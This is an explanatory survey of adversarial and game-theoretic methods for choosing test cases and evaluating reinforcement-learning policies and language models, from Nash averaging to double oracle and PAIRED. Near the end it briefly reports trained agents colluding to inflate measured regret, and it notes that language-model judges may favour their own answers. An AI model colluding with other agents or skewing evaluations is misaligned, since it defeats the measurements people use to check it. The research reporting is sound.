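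This selection can't inherit the blind spots of old models in the way RPOSST can, although the researchers used some model scores to tune one setting. They checked the selection on randomly held-out models and not on a stronger group, so its robustness to new levels of ability is plausible but untested. The method also needs a meaningful description of each test case. A racing developer could describe tracks and weather this way, but two opponents with similar descriptions may drive very differently.

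Yao and colleagues warn that errors can cancel out in any single test score. A selection of test cases that overrates a model's coding and underrates its mathematics can get the overall score almost exactly right. They therefore also report the error for each of five skills. A developer using RPOSST could do something similar by adding a target weighting for each group of test cases whose score matters on its own.

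### Making the test safer for new policies

The most direct protection is a wider set of tuning policies. If the developer adds D to the three-policy example, the best pair becomes c1 and c3, with weights of about 0.55 and 0.45.

| Short test | Error on A | Error on B | Error on C | Error on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2 and c3, built without D | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| c1 and c3, built with D | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

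The largest error over all four policies falls from 0.30 to 0.19, but the test is now less accurate for B. Whether D is worth including depends on how likely the developer thinks such a policy is. The extreme policies that Morrill and colleagues recommend should also stay within a reasonable range, because no two-case test from a large pool would be accurate if the developer added every conceivable column of results.

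Extremely weak policies are easier to find than extremely strong ones, because every training run produces weak ones early on. Policies stronger than the current best don't exist yet, but the developer could approximate them by giving the best existing policy an advantage, such as a faster car, as long as the results stay realistic.

The developer can also look for this problem in the existing matrix, without new runs, by building a short test from the weaker half of the tuning policies and checking it on the strongest ones, as Zhang and colleagues did with language models. If the error rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the developer has good reason to distrust the final test on the next generation of policies.

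When stronger policies become available, the developer should run a few of them on the whole pool and rebuild the test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give similar advice, and say their recommended benchmarks suit one version of their table and aren't a permanent list. Adding five policies to the Gran Turismo matrix would take 4,600 races. Scores from the old and new tests aren't directly comparable, so the developer would have to retest any older candidate still under consideration.

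Random audits can show when the test needs rebuilding. The developer picks some candidates at random, runs them on the whole pool and calculates their actual errors. If 10 audited candidates all have errors below 0.12, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of all candidates exceed that level. With 30 audits, the figure drops to 10%. Audits therefore detect a general shift well but will usually miss a rare, badly misjudged policy. The developer should also run the candidate about to be released on the whole pool, since an error there would do the most harm. That check doesn't replace the random audits, which can also catch candidates that the test underrates.

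Corrected estimators build the audit into every score. The version that Zhang and colleagues tested, called augmented inverse propensity weighting, starts with a random sample of n questions out of N. A regression then predicts the new model's result on every question from the older models' results. The estimate is

average result on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on the other questions − average prediction on the sample)

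The second part adjusts for a sample that happens to be easier or harder than the rest. If the predictions are useless and give the same number for every question, this part is zero and the estimate is just the plain average. That explains why the method still works on unfamiliar models, though it helps less. On stronger models, it reduced the error by 13% with 50 questions but by only 2% with 200.

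A developer could combine this idea with RPOSST by adding a few random test cases to the fixed ones. The program would use the fixed results to predict the candidate's result on every test case in the pool, then correct the predicted full score by the average error on the random test cases. For the policy that looks like C but scores 1.0 on c1, the program would use c2 and c3 to predict C's results and a full score of 0.30. One random test case would raise this to 1.10 if it were c1 and leave it unchanged otherwise. The average over the three possibilities is 0.57, the correct full score, but any single estimate is far off.

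If the pool is large, the developer would need perhaps ten or more random test cases for the correction to be useful, which would remove much of the benefit of a test with only two cases.

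## Games in which the test cases try to make policies fail

Besides measuring policies accurately, a developer may want to know which conditions would hurt the policies most and how well policies can do under those conditions. The developer can find out by reversing the game, so that the payoff is the policy's score instead of the test error. The test side then tries to lower that score, and the policy side tries to raise it.

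### The score as the payoff

The three-policy example works for this game as well:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| c2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| c3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The test side spreads weight over the three test cases to minimize the score, and the policy side chooses how often to use each policy to maximize it. The game has no target weighting and no limit on the number of test cases.

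Suppose the policy side uses A with probability p and B the rest of the time. The expected score is 0.1 + 0.7p on c2 and 0.8 − 0.8p on c3. Using A more often helps on c2 but hurts on c3, so the policy side does best by making the two scores equal, at p = 7/15, where both are about 0.43. This mixture scores 0.79 on c1, so the test side has no reason to use c1.

If the test side puts weight w on c2 and the rest on c3, A scores 0.8w and B scores 0.8 − 0.7w. These scores are equal at w = 8/15, where both are again about 0.43. C scores only 0.35, so the policy side leaves it out. The hardest weights for c1, c2 and c3 are therefore 0, 8/15 and 7/15, and no mixture of the three policies can guarantee more than about 0.43.

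The policy mix is the same as the adversary's mix in the measurement game, because in both games it makes c2 and c3 interchangeable. But the weights on c2 and c3 differ. In the measurement game they were 0.6 and 0.4, which kept every error at or below 0.12, while the hardest weights underrate A by 0.17.

They are also a poor way to rank the policies:

| Criterion | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
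|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Hardest weights | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Worst single test case | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The plain average ranks A first, but A and B tie under the hardest weights. The policies that the policy side mixes always tie under these weights, because it would drop any policy that scored lower than the others. So the hardest weights can't rank the best policies when the solution mixes them.

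The last row shows how much the guarantee of 0.43 depends on mixing. A developer who must release a single policy can guarantee at most 0.2, by releasing C, but few would want to because C has the lowest average of the three. The hardest weights are more useful as a guide to further training, since they point to A's failure on c3 and B's on c2.

### What the equilibrium certifies

The limit of 0.43 is easy to check, even without knowing how the test side found its weights, because of Yao's principle, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao published in 1977. Yao was interested in how fast randomised algorithms can be. For any probability distribution over the inputs, some deterministic algorithm has the lowest average running time. No randomised algorithm can have a lower expected time than this on its own worst input.

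With scores instead of running times, the inequality points the other way. For any weights w on the test cases and any mixture p of the policies,

min over i of Σ_j p_j R_ij ≤ Σ_i Σ_j w_i p_j R_ij ≤ max over j of Σ_i w_i R_ij

The left side is the mixture's score on its worst test case, which can't be higher than its average score under w. That average can't be higher than the score of the best single policy under w. Any set of weights therefore gives an upper limit on the worst-case score of every mixture. In the example, equal weights give a limit of 0.60, because A, the best policy under them, scores 0.60. The hardest weights give 0.43, which by the minimax theorem is the lowest limit any weights can give.

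Yao's principle applies to the problem itself when the comparison covers every possible algorithm, but here it covers only three policies. Policy D, from the discussion of unfamiliar candidates, scores 0.0 on c1 and 0.9 on both c2 and c3, so it scores 0.9 under the supposedly hardest weights. If the developer adds D to the matrix, the guaranteed score rises to 0.56 and the weight on c1 rises from 0 to 0.38. The hardest weights depend on the weaknesses of the policies in the matrix, so they can change completely when the developer adds another.

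### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed using this game to rate systems. Its method, Nash averaging, rates each policy by its average score under the equilibrium weights. If a game has several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly, so the ratings are unique. The paper described a larger game in which both players choose policies and test cases, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves that the simpler game is equivalent for this purpose. The Nash averages in the three-policy example are therefore the scores under the hardest weights.

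The main advantage of Nash averaging is that copies of a test case don't change the ratings. Suppose the pool contains ten copies of c3. The plain average then gives A 0.15, B 0.73 and C 0.38, so A falls from first place to last. Under Nash averaging, the ten copies share c3's original weight of 7/15, and every rating stays the same. Copies of policies don't change the ratings either. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that, apart from the computing time, developers can safely include every task and system they have.

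Balduzzi and colleagues tried the method on published results for 20 agents in 54 Atari games, counting a human player and a program that moved at random as agents. Several agents, including the human, tied for first place. They took this as a sign that machines had not yet surpassed people on Atari, and that the usual averages were too favorable to machines because the collection contained too many games that suited them.

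All agents with a positive probability in the equilibrium must tie, so the tie is weak evidence that the human and the best programs were about equally good overall. It does mean that the human was useful to the policy side, probably because people did much better than machines in a few games. Balduzzi and colleagues also used a standard linear-programming solver, which finds an equilibrium but not necessarily the most even one, so the ratings of agents outside the leading group could depend on the solver.

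Small changes in the data can also cause large changes in the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues take three agents that beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and gradually give the first agent an advantage. All three keep the same rating until the advantage passes a certain size. The equilibrium then uses only the first agent, and the second agent's rating drops at once from a 50% chance of winning to about 18%. With results as noisy as the Gran Turismo win rates, a few more races could cause such a jump.

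Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The equilibrium weights are only as good as the data, and the method can't detect a difference between two tasks if that difference affects none of the agents tested. The user also can't choose the weights, and may have good reasons to disagree with them. They call the equilibrium "a harsh master" because it is always adversarial.

The advice to include everything is risky if any task is faulty, because the test side would put all its weight on a single task that no policy can do. Easy tasks do no harm because the test side ignores them.

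### Rating language models with three players

Public leaderboards for language models have the same problem with copies. On many leaderboards, users submit prompts, a judge compares two models' answers, and the models receive Elo ratings, a chess system that estimates strength from wins and losses. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that these ratings reflect average performance over whatever prompts people submit. In a simulation, they repeatedly added models that had improved in whatever way gave them the highest Elo rating, and the models specialised in the skills that the prompts over-represented.

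Comparing two answers to a prompt requires a game with three players. One picks a prompt, and the other two, the king and the rebel, each pick a model. The king and the rebel each gain when their own model gives the better answer. If both pick the same model, the rebel is penalised, which stops them from settling on the same favourite. The prompt player's payoff is the size of the difference between the two answers. This player gains nothing from a prompt that every model answers equally badly, and so looks for prompts that separate the strongest models rather than prompts that make them fail.

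This game is no longer zero-sum, which makes it much harder to use. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and each player can pick any equilibrium strategy without knowing which one the opponent picked. Liu and colleagues use driving as an example of what can go wrong in other games. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but the theory doesn't determine which one to use. To choose an equilibrium, they start with strategies that are as evenly spread as possible and follow a gradual path to one. The usual measure of evenness counts copies of a prompt separately, so they designed one that counts them as a single prompt.

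The researchers tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Then they added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo ranking had fallen sharply after 250 extra prompts, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even after 500. When the researchers switched back to the usual measure of evenness, copies could affect the equilibrium rankings too.

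The result supports the claim about copies but not the claim that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model, because, as Liu and colleagues warn, models may prefer their own answers. Their guarantee covers only exact copies. Rankings changed gradually when the added prompts were merely similar, and someone trying to manipulate a leaderboard would probably submit similar prompts. The method also needs many comparisons. With 136 pairs of models and eight judgements per pair on each prompt, the first 500 prompts required 544,000 judgements.

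### The same game during training

So far the policies have been fixed. If the policy side can train a new policy in response to the weights, the game becomes a training method.

The best-known example is boosting, which Freund and Schapire developed together with the Hedge rule. In boosting, the test cases are training examples and the policies are simple classifiers, such as rules that decide whether an email is spam by looking at a single word. The program raises the weight of the examples that the latest classifier got wrong, trains another classifier on the new weights, and repeats.

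The minimax theorem explains why this can turn weak classifiers into a strong one. Suppose that for every weighting of the training examples, some simple classifier gets at least 60% of the weighted examples right. Then there must be a single mixture of classifiers in which, for each example, classifiers with at least 60% of the probability give the right answer. If these classifiers vote with their probabilities as weights, the majority is right on every training example. Racing policies can't be combined so easily, because averaging two drivers' steering commands may send the car into a wall. A mixture of drivers therefore has to pick one of them at random.

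Group distributionally robust optimisation applies the idea to whole groups of examples. For a model with parameters θ and B groups, it looks for

min over θ of (max over q of Σ_b q_b L_b(θ))

where L_b(θ) is the average loss on group b and q is a set of weights on the groups. An ordinary average can hide a high loss on a small group, but here the test side would put all its weight on that group.

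Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, used this game to train language models on mathematics. They sorted the problems into ten groups according to how often the model had recently solved them, and moved problems between groups as the model improved. A learning rule similar to Hedge then gave more weight to groups with a high loss. In a separate experiment, they kept the weights equal but let a second rule decide how many answers the model should attempt for each group, with an average of four per problem. The table shows how often at least one of eight answers was right:

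| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary training | Adversarial weights | Adversarial number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

These are averages over benchmarks at the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show whether the worst group improved. In a smaller experiment on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with ordinary training and 39.6% with adversarial weights.

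### What fails when the policy is a neural network

Panaganti and colleagues prove that this kind of training works under certain conditions. The groups must be fixed, and each group's loss must be a convex function of the model's parameters. The model learns by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the weighted loss, while the test side updates its weights with a rule like Hedge. After T rounds with the best step sizes, the expected worst-group loss of the model with the average parameters exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

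DG/√T + M√(ln B / (2T))

D is the largest distance between two allowed settings of the parameters, G limits the size of the gradients, and M is the largest possible loss. The first term comes from the model's regret and the second from the test side's. As in RPOSST, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

Panaganti and colleagues say that neural networks don't meet these conditions, and that the theorem is only an idealised way to think about their method. Two steps of the proof fail for neural networks.

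Two guarantees that hold with a convex loss can fail for neural networks. The first is that the average of several good parameter settings is also good. Two neural networks can behave identically while storing the same features in a different order, and averaging their parameters may produce a useless network. The second is low regret, which means that gradient descent eventually does almost as well as the best fixed parameters would have done. With a neural network, gradient descent may settle on much worse parameters.

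A developer can avoid the averaging problem by saving the network from every round and picking one at random for each use. The expected loss of this mixture is exactly the average of the networks' losses, however complicated each network is. The guarantee then holds if the developer can find a nearly optimal network for each new set of weights, but nobody can currently certify that reinforcement learning has found one. The measurement game doesn't have this problem because its policies are already trained.

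The language-model experiments also differ from the theory in that the test side didn't respond directly to the failure rate, which turned out to be helpful. The training method judges each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same problem, so a problem the model always gets wrong produces almost the same signal as one it always gets right. This probably explains why the weights moved towards problems the model could already solve some of the time instead of concentrating on unsolvable ones.

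### Why a low score can be the wrong thing to look for

If the test side responds to the raw score and the pool contains an opponent that no policy can beat, the test side puts all its weight on that opponent and every policy scores zero. Every mixture of policies is then equally good, so the solution doesn't help the policy side choose among them.

An almost unbeatable test case can do more harm. Suppose the developer adds c4, on which A scores 0.05, B 0.04 and C 0.03. The policy side will now use A 94% of the time, because A does slightly better on c4. Compared with the earlier mixture, this raises the policy side's score on c4 by about 0.005 but lowers its score on c3 from 0.43 to 0.05.

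Balduzzi and colleagues reduced this problem on Atari by rescaling each game so that the best agent scored 1 and the worst 0, which keeps an almost impossible game from looking harder than the rest. But the same rescaling would turn the results on c4 into 1, 0.5 and 0, so differences that may be just noise would count as much as the difference between a good driver and a bad one.

Minimax regret solves the problem without stretching the scale. The regret of a policy on a test case is the best achievable result on that test case minus the policy's own result. (This is separate from the regret of a learning rule.) The test side now looks for the largest regret, and the policy side tries to keep it small. If the three policies represent the best that anyone can do, the regrets are:

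| | Best result | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| c2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| c3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| c4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Largest | | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The test side puts no weight on c4 because no policy has much regret there. The best mixture is again A with probability 7/15 and B with probability 8/15, and its largest regret is 0.37. Without c4, the score game and the regret game have the same solution because the best results on c2 and c3 happen to be equal. A developer who has to release a single policy would choose B instead of C by this criterion.

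Regret's weakness is that it depends on the best achievable result, which nobody knows for certain. If the developer uses the best result in the matrix instead, a test case that defeats all current policies looks impossible, even if a later policy will pass it. Adding a policy can also change how the existing ones rank. For example, if someone trains a specialist that scores 1.0 on c2 and zero on everything else, B's largest regret rises from 0.7 to 0.9. B then falls behind A and C, even though the results of all three are unchanged.

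### Regret against payoff in team games

*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) compares the two criteria in a version of capture the flag. A blue team must find a red flag hidden in one of several places, and only the red team knows which. These places act as test cases, because blue needs a strategy that works reasonably well for all of them.

Aggarwal and How describe a guarantee based on regret: whatever the probabilities of the hiding places, blue's expected payoff is at least the expected best result minus blue's largest regret. In the three-policy example with equal weights on c1, c2 and c3, the expected best result is 0.87, so the mixture must score at least 0.87 − 0.37 = 0.50, and it actually scores 0.55. The score game guarantees only 0.43, whatever the weights. The regret guarantee is higher here because it takes into account how easy the test cases are. However, Aggarwal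 and How stress that a better guarantee doesn't mean the strategy will score higher.

Both criteria can lead to wasted effort on a rare case, so Aggarwal and How also restrict the test side. If blue originally gave a group of hiding places no more than a chosen probability, that group must remain unlikely. The test side can distribute the rest of the probability as it likes. This restriction plays a similar role to the CVaR level in RPOSST, but it allows a common case to become certain, whereas CVaR limits how much each probability can grow.

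In a small game with five possible actions under this limit, the regret-based strategy had a higher average payoff over the allowed probabilities than the payoff-based strategy (0.735 compared with 0.696), but a much lower worst-case payoff (0.435 compared with 0.627).

For the main experiment, Aggarwal and How trained neural-network teams on a map with three hiding places. Blue initially gave the left flag a probability of 10%, and the test side could raise this to at most 15%. They trained blue in four ways against each of three fixed red strategies, and repeated all 12 runs from 24 different starting points. Blue received 1 for a capture and −1 otherwise, so a difference of 0.1 corresponds to five percentage points in the capture rate. The table shows the worst-case regret of the limited regret-based method minus that of each alternative, so negative numbers favour the regret-based method.

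| Red strategy | Training for the expected probabilities | Regret with no limit on the test side | Payoff with the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.18 | −0.63 | +0.01 |
| Second | −0.15 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Third | −0.16 | −0.06 | +0.01 |

Preparing for changed probabilities clearly helped, since all three differences in the first column of results were larger than chance would easily explain. The limit on the test side mattered a great deal against one red strategy. In a run that Aggarwal and How describe, the unlimited test side made blue train against the rare left flag almost the whole time, and blue then did badly against the two common flags.

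But they found no consistent advantage of regret over payoff. The 95% confidence intervals for the last column all include zero and together run from −0.04 to +0.08, so any difference in the capture rate is probably below four percentage points. Payoff had a better worst-case payoff against the second red strategy, and regret had a better average payoff against the third. With so many comparisons, one or both of these differences could easily be due to chance.

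The map may explain the similar results. Regret is the best result minus the payoff, so if the best result is the same for every hiding place, minimising the largest regret is the same problem as maximising the lowest payoff. In the run described in detail, both limited test sides began by putting at least 85% of the probability on the right-hand flag. Estimating the best results may also have reduced the advantage of regret. Training a separate team for every hiding place would have taken too much computing, so during training Aggarwal and How estimated these results from the teams they already had.

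A developer can check for this before choosing a criterion by comparing the best known results across the test cases. If the results are nearly equal, the score is the simpler payoff and gives almost the same weights. If some test cases are close to impossible, as c4 is, the raw score will mislead the test side, and even a rough estimate of the best achievable result is probably better than none.

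## Generating new test cases instead of picking from a pool

The guarantees for RPOSST compare short tests built from the same pool, so they don't cover conditions missing from that pool. If all 46 opponents in a racing pool drive on a dry track, no weighting of them will show how a policy handles rain. A developer with a simulator can create new test cases by changing its settings, but there are usually far too many combinations to try them all, so the developer has to search for the useful ones. Any guarantee then depends on how good the search is.

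### The double-oracle loop

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced an algorithm for games with too many options to list. In its example, a robot crosses a building while an opponent tries to watch it with hidden sensors. With two sensors and 100 possible positions, the opponent has 4,950 options, and the robot has even more possible paths.

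Their algorithm starts with one option for each player and adds others only when they help. Computer scientists call a search that always returns the best option an oracle. This algorithm needs one for each player, hence its name, double oracle. In the game where the payoff is a policy's score, each round has four steps:

1. Solve the game on the current test cases and policies, which gives a mix for each side.
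2. Search all possible test cases for the one on which the current policy mix scores lowest.
3. Search all possible policies for the one that scores highest on the current mix of test cases.
4. Add whatever is new and repeat, or stop if nothing is new.

The two searches also bound the value of the full game. The policy mix's score on the test case from step 2 is a lower bound and, by Yao's principle, the score of the policy from step 3 is an upper bound. A developer can stop once the two bounds are close enough.

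If the loop starts with c1 and policy A in the three-policy example, it goes through four rounds:

| Round | Test cases | Policies | Value of the small game | Limits on the full value | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c1 | A | 1.00 | 0 to 1.00 | c3 |
| 2 | c1, c3 | A | 0 | 0 to 0.80 | B |
| 3 | c1, c3 | A, B | 0.67 | 0.22 to 0.67 | c2 |
| 4 | c1, c2, c3 | A, B | 0.43 | 0.43 to 0.43 | Nothing |

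In round 3, the policy side uses A one time in six and B otherwise. This mix scores 0.67 on both c1 and c3, but the search finds c2, where the mix scores only 0.22. The loop ends at the solution of the full game without adding policy C.

Leaving out useless options can save a lot of time. On a small map with 328 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues took 104 seconds to solve the whole game as one linear program, but 8.4 seconds and 47 rounds to solve it with double oracle.

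When both players have a finite number of options, the loop must end, because every round before the last adds at least one new option. But it can take a very long time. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, describe a game in which each player picks a whole number. The player with the larger number wins one point, or two if it is larger by exactly one. The best reply is never more than one above the largest number already in play, so the largest number rises by at most one per round. If 20 yes-or-no decisions encode each number, there are about a million numbers, and the loop can take hundreds of thousands of rounds. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough, even for very large games.

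Simulator settings such as speed or friction can take infinitely many values. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) proved that the loop still gets as close to an equilibrium as the user likes in a finite number of rounds, provided that the ranges of settings are closed and bounded and the payoff changes continuously with the settings. Many test results don't meet the second condition. In Racing Arrows, for example, a tiny change of angle can turn a win into a loss.

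### When the search misses the best addition

These proofs also assume that each search finds the best possible addition. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) states that each player must be able to solve its search problem to global optimality. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) relaxes this assumption, proving that if every search comes within ε of the best option, neither player can gain more than ε by departing from the final solution. But developers who search by random changes, evolution or a language model don't know how large ε is for their searches.

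A missed test case can only make the policies look safer than they are. Suppose the search in round 3 of the example misses c2. It finds no test case on which the policy mix scores below 0.67, so the loop stops and the developer concludes that the mix guarantees a score of 0.67, when it actually guarantees only 0.22.

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Code-Space Response Oracles* how much the result can depend on the search. They ran a version of the loop for rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 throws per match, using a language model to write each new policy as a program. After 20 rounds, they measured the worst loss of the final mix of policies against 43 programs, most of them from old competitions. The loss was about 25 points when an evolutionary search improved each program, 32 to 38 with simpler rounds of revision, and 67 when the model had a single attempt. When they trained a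 neural network instead, it was 423. The figures varied considerably between runs, so the order of the best methods is uncertain, and an opponent outside the 43 could cause a larger loss.

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) is the closest current example with generated test cases. GPT-5.2 writes both environments and policies as Python programs. The researchers run every policy in every environment 100 times, solve the resulting game, and ask the model for several altered versions of the latest environment. They keep the version on which the equilibrium mix of policies does worst. The model then writes a new policy for that environment alone, whereas double oracle would search for the best policy against the whole mix of environments.

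The latest policy often failed on environments generated earlier in the run, while the equilibrium mix kept its performance on them. The evidence from unfamiliar environments is weaker. On three standard mazes, the mix and the latest policy both scored 1.00. In an unfamiliar town in a driving simulator, the mix scored 0.71, the latest policy 0.62, and an equal mixture of all the policies 0.13. Sygkounas and colleagues averaged these scores over only two runs, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.62 could easily be due to chance.

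### Searching for the failures of one policy

An older approach keeps a single policy fixed and searches only for test cases that make it fail. Random search works badly when failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 attempts to stay standing. Learning to recognise dangerous starting positions from so few falls would have taken more runs than training the humanoid did.

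Researchers testing a humanoid's control policy used training records from earlier copies of the policy, which fell more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from each starting position. Their program then drew a batch of random positions, ran the finished policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. In the median case, this cut the number of runs needed to find a failure by a factor of 3,100 for the humanoid and 198 for a simulated car. The method depends on the early copies failing in similar ways to the final one.

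Because the search deliberately picks dangerous situations, its list of failures can't be used directly to work out how often the policy fails in normal use. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this in a separate calculation. If the program picks a type of situation 100 times as often as it occurs naturally, each failure there counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is right on average, even with a poor predictor, as long as the program sometimes picks every type of situation in which the policy can fail.

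Newer methods are designed to learn more from each simulator run. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict how a whole episode would unfold, not just whether it ends in failure. With the same number of simulator runs, their best combinations found more new failures than the strongest earlier combinations: on average, 29% more in a parking task, 22% more with a humanoid, and 79% more in a driving task.

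Xu and colleagues also found a problem in how researchers had evaluated earlier methods. The training records include failures by unfinished policies that the finished policy may no longer make. When they reran the parking cases, 71 of the recorded failures, more than half, had become passes. A developer who builds a test from old copies' results should also rerun the cases on the finished policy.

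*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses stand-ins that are easier to run, such as a simulator or a related policy, and corrects their predictions with a few runs of the real system. This method found up to twice as many failures as the strongest alternative. *ProbeAgent* (2026) searches for distinct kinds of failure. When an agent fails a task, the method generates a new task, checks that it is valid, and tests whether the same error recurs.

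### Fuzzing and impossible test cases

Fuzzing is a software testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs until something breaks. MDPFuzz adapts it to reinforcement learning by making small changes to stored situations. It favours situations where a small change makes a large difference to the reward, and those that lead the policy into unusual states. According to *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), an earlier replication found that MDPFuzz's model of unusual states is effective but slow.

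In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared MDPFuzz, four other fuzzers and random testing on three tasks. MDPFuzz found the most failures, but a method designed to explore found more varied ones. Random testing beat many of the specialised methods on simple tasks, so its absence from many earlier studies is a serious gap.

A fuzzer can also create situations that no policy could survive, such as a car heading for a wall at full speed from a metre away. Kang and colleagues therefore counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy passed the same test case. This rules out impossible cases but also discards some solvable ones that the second policy fails.

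### Selecting test cases with many policies

Even a valid failure may be a quirk of the policy that the search targeted. The method of Betten and colleagues, called Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, looks for test cases that are difficult for policies in general. It runs m policies on each candidate test case and calculates

difficulty = (number of policies that fail) / m, if at least one policy passes

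A test case that every policy fails gets a difficulty of zero. This rule guarantees that every selected case can be passed, but it excludes any case that only a stronger, future policy could pass.

To keep the test cases varied, the method stores them in an archive, a grid with two axes. One axis measures how much the policies' observations differ as they play on from a test case. The other measures how confident the policies are in their choice of action. Each cell keeps only the most difficult case found for it, so a very difficult case can't displace an easier one in another cell.

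The four simplified Atari games in the experiments were Asterix, Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders, from the MinAtar collection. Betten and colleagues ranked their trained policies by reward and assigned them alternately to a selection group of 15 and an evaluation group of 20, so the two groups were about equally strong. They also fixed the random numbers in each test case so that every policy faced the same situation.

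The candidate test cases came from two sources. In each of 1,000 generations, a genetic algorithm took 200 cases from the archive, changed them at random, and kept any that were more difficult than the case already in their cell. MDPFuzz, which worked only against the best policy, supplied at least 20,000 failures for the method to filter. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the evaluating policies' failure rate when 15 policies were used to select the cases instead of one.

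| Game | Increase with the genetic algorithm | Increase with MDPFuzz | MDPFuzz cases that at least one selecting policy passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 23 | 5 | 74% |
| Breakout | 15 | 17 | 63% |
| Seaquest | 14 | 10 | 89% |
| Space Invaders | 6 | 6 | 38% |

The figures for the genetic algorithm probably understate the benefit of using several policies, because even the single-policy selection chose from candidates evolved to defeat 15 policies. In Breakout, cases that one policy selected from these candidates defeated 44% of the evaluating policies, compared with about 25% when the algorithm used one policy throughout. In Space Invaders, there was little room for improvement because the cases selected with one policy already defeated 88%. The last column shows why the rule about passing matters. In Space Invaders, all the selecting policies failed most of the MDPFuzz cases, and Betten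 and colleagues suspect that many of these cases were impossible.

The simulation work grows in proportion to the number of selecting policies, but the benefit doesn't, probably because each added policy raises the highest possible difficulty by less. By the formula, a third policy raises it from 0.50 to 0.67, while a sixteenth raises it by only about 0.004.

To test the archive, Betten and colleagues compared it with a list of the 2,500 most difficult cases, chosen without regard to variety. In Space Invaders, policies encountered about 31 distinct observations per test case with the archive, compared with 2.3 with the list. The archive also produced more distinct observations in Asterix and Seaquest, but slightly fewer in Breakout. On the Asterix list, one of the 20 evaluating policies accounted for 91% of the passes, so the list did little to distinguish among the other 19.

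Multi-Policy Test Case Selection rates each test case separately instead of solving a game, so it has no equilibrium, weights or regret bound. Its ratings can still favor the same test cases as a game would. In the three-policy example, if a score below 0.5 counts as a failure, c2 and c3 have a difficulty of 2/3 and c1 has 1/3, and the equilibrium also puts weight only on c2 and c3. But ten copies of c3 would all get the same high rating, so the method relies on the archive to remove them. In the equilibrium, the copies would share c3's weight.

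### Environments designed to produce regret

Regret is another way to avoid impossible test cases. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses it in a training method called PAIRED. A generator designs environments for two policies, the main policy and a rival, and its reward is the rival's score minus the main policy's score. If neither policy can reach the exit of a maze, both score zero and the generator gets no reward. Its reward is highest for mazes that the rival can solve and the main policy can't.

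Dennis and colleagues showed that if training reaches an equilibrium, the main policy minimises its largest regret. In their maze experiments, PAIRED did better on unfamiliar mazes than training on random environments or on environments designed only to lower the policy's score. But ordinary training may never reach the equilibrium, and the rival's score may be a poor estimate of the best possible score.

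Later work found both problems in practice. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that PAIRED did about as well as training on random mazes, but did very badly when the exit was behind a locked door. The rival had trained on the same mazes as the main policy, so neither had learned to use a key, and a maze that required one looked impossible. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an attempt to use PAIRED in robotics, where the generator could change a joint's resistance during an episode. The generator and the rival learned to collude, which raised the measured regret without producing a fair comparison.

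Many later methods have dropped the rival. *PACE* (2026) describes one of them, prioritized level replay, which stores environments and more often reuses those that seem most useful for learning, based on the main policy's own episodes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) keeps the environments with the highest estimated regret and, in one version, makes small random edits to create new ones. It trains policies on these environments to discourage them from learning a goal that only happens to coincide with the intended one. *SPADE* (2026) generates environments as executable programs and estimates regret using hints.

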